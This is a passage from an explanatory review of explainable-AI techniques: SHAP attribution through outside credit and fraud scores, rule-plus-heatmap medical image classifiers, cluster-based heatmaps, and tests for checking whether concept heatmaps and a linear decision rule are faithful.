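Their other main test simulated a bank that uses its own data along with a fraud score and a credit score from outside companies. SHAP on the bank's model showed that both scores were important, which would not help an applicant who did not know what went into them. Passing the attributions back through the companies' models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed a payment. The companies could calculate these attributions without sharing their models, provided they used the same baseline applicants.

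A knife score of 0.9 poses the same problem as the credit score if nobody knows what produced it. For high-stakes decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest using an interpretable model, or a method with stronger guarantees, where feasible.

### Systems that combine rules and heatmaps

Ullah, Guzmán-Aroca and colleagues (2025), in *A novel explainable AI framework for medical image classification*, built a system to classify X-rays, ultrasound, brain scans, tissue samples and pictures of the retina. A neural network extracts features from each image, and the system summarises them with 26 statistics, such as mean, skewness and entropy. It selects the most informative statistics and gives them to a decision tree and to RuleFit, which combines short rules in a sparse linear model. Heatmaps show the mean, skewness and entropy of the network's feature maps across the image.

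Someone can follow a rule that compares the entropy of deep features with a threshold, but the rule has no obvious medical meaning. Two images with very different contents can have the same entropy. The heatmaps do not explain the rule, because they weight the feature maps by properties of the network's dense layer, not by how the tree or rules use the statistics. A bright area may therefore not be what led to the diagnosis. Medical experts confirmed the results, which is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but the experts could not tell from a heatmap whether it was faithful.

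Boubekki and Clemmensen connect their heatmaps more closely to the classifier. They group similar features from the training images into clusters, then divide a new photograph into regions according to the nearest cluster. A user sees training examples for each region and a second map showing how strongly each region supports the original network's class.

They also tested whether the clusters could classify birds by themselves. The original network was right 79.1% of the time. A classifier based on how much of the photograph belonged to each cluster reached 75.2% with clusters from the last block of layers, but only 52.8% when the clusters also used two earlier blocks. The earlier blocks produce more detailed maps, but the drop in accuracy suggests that some of this detail has little to do with what distinguishes the species, so a more detailed map may be a worse account of the decision.

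In the cooking-video system by Roy and colleagues, a heatmap for the "carrot" label could show where in the frame the network found the carrot, which the system's own explanations leave out. When the system confuses a carrot with an orange, the user could then check whether the network was responding to the right object.

### Checking a layered explanation

The arithmetic is easiest to check. In the kitchen example, the concept heatmaps should add up to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the weighted total should be 3.1. These totals depend on using the same baseline throughout. If the knife heatmap used a black clip with a knife score of 0.1, its attributions would add up to 0.8 and, once weighted, would no longer match the 1.2 that SHAP gives on the rule. Correct totals rule out some calculation mistakes, but they do not show that the credit went to the right regions.

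Checking whether a heatmap depends on the extractor requires a separate test. Replacing the extractor's weights with random ones should change the heatmap. Heatmaps for unrelated concepts should also differ from each other. If "knife" and "carrot" always produce the same heatmap, either the tool is insensitive to the concept or the extractor uses the same evidence for both. Covering each object and measuring both concept scores would help distinguish these explanations.

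The most informative way to test whether the chopping board affects the knife score is to change the scene. An engineer could film the same action on a plain worktop, then film an empty board with no knife, carrot or hands in view. If the score falls in the first clip and rises above its average in the second, the board affects it. The changes need not equal the heatmap's 0.42, because an attribution is not a prediction of the effect of removing one object.

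A linear decision stage makes this test easier to interpret. Suppose the plain worktop lowers the knife score from 0.9 to 0.5 and the motion score from 0.7 to 0.5, and leaves the carrot score at 0.8. The rule then gives 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.3, so the system still reports carrot-cutting. The engineer only needs to measure the concept scores, because the rest follows exactly from the rule. If the system's result differs from the rule's, the system must be using something outside the rule, such as a residual connection.

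These tests can all succeed on one clip by luck, so the engineer should repeat them on clips where objects that usually appear together are separated, such as knives without boards and carrots without knives. Correcting the concept scores on the same clips would also test the decision stage, since a heatmap centred on the blade does not show that the rule uses the knife score only for knives.
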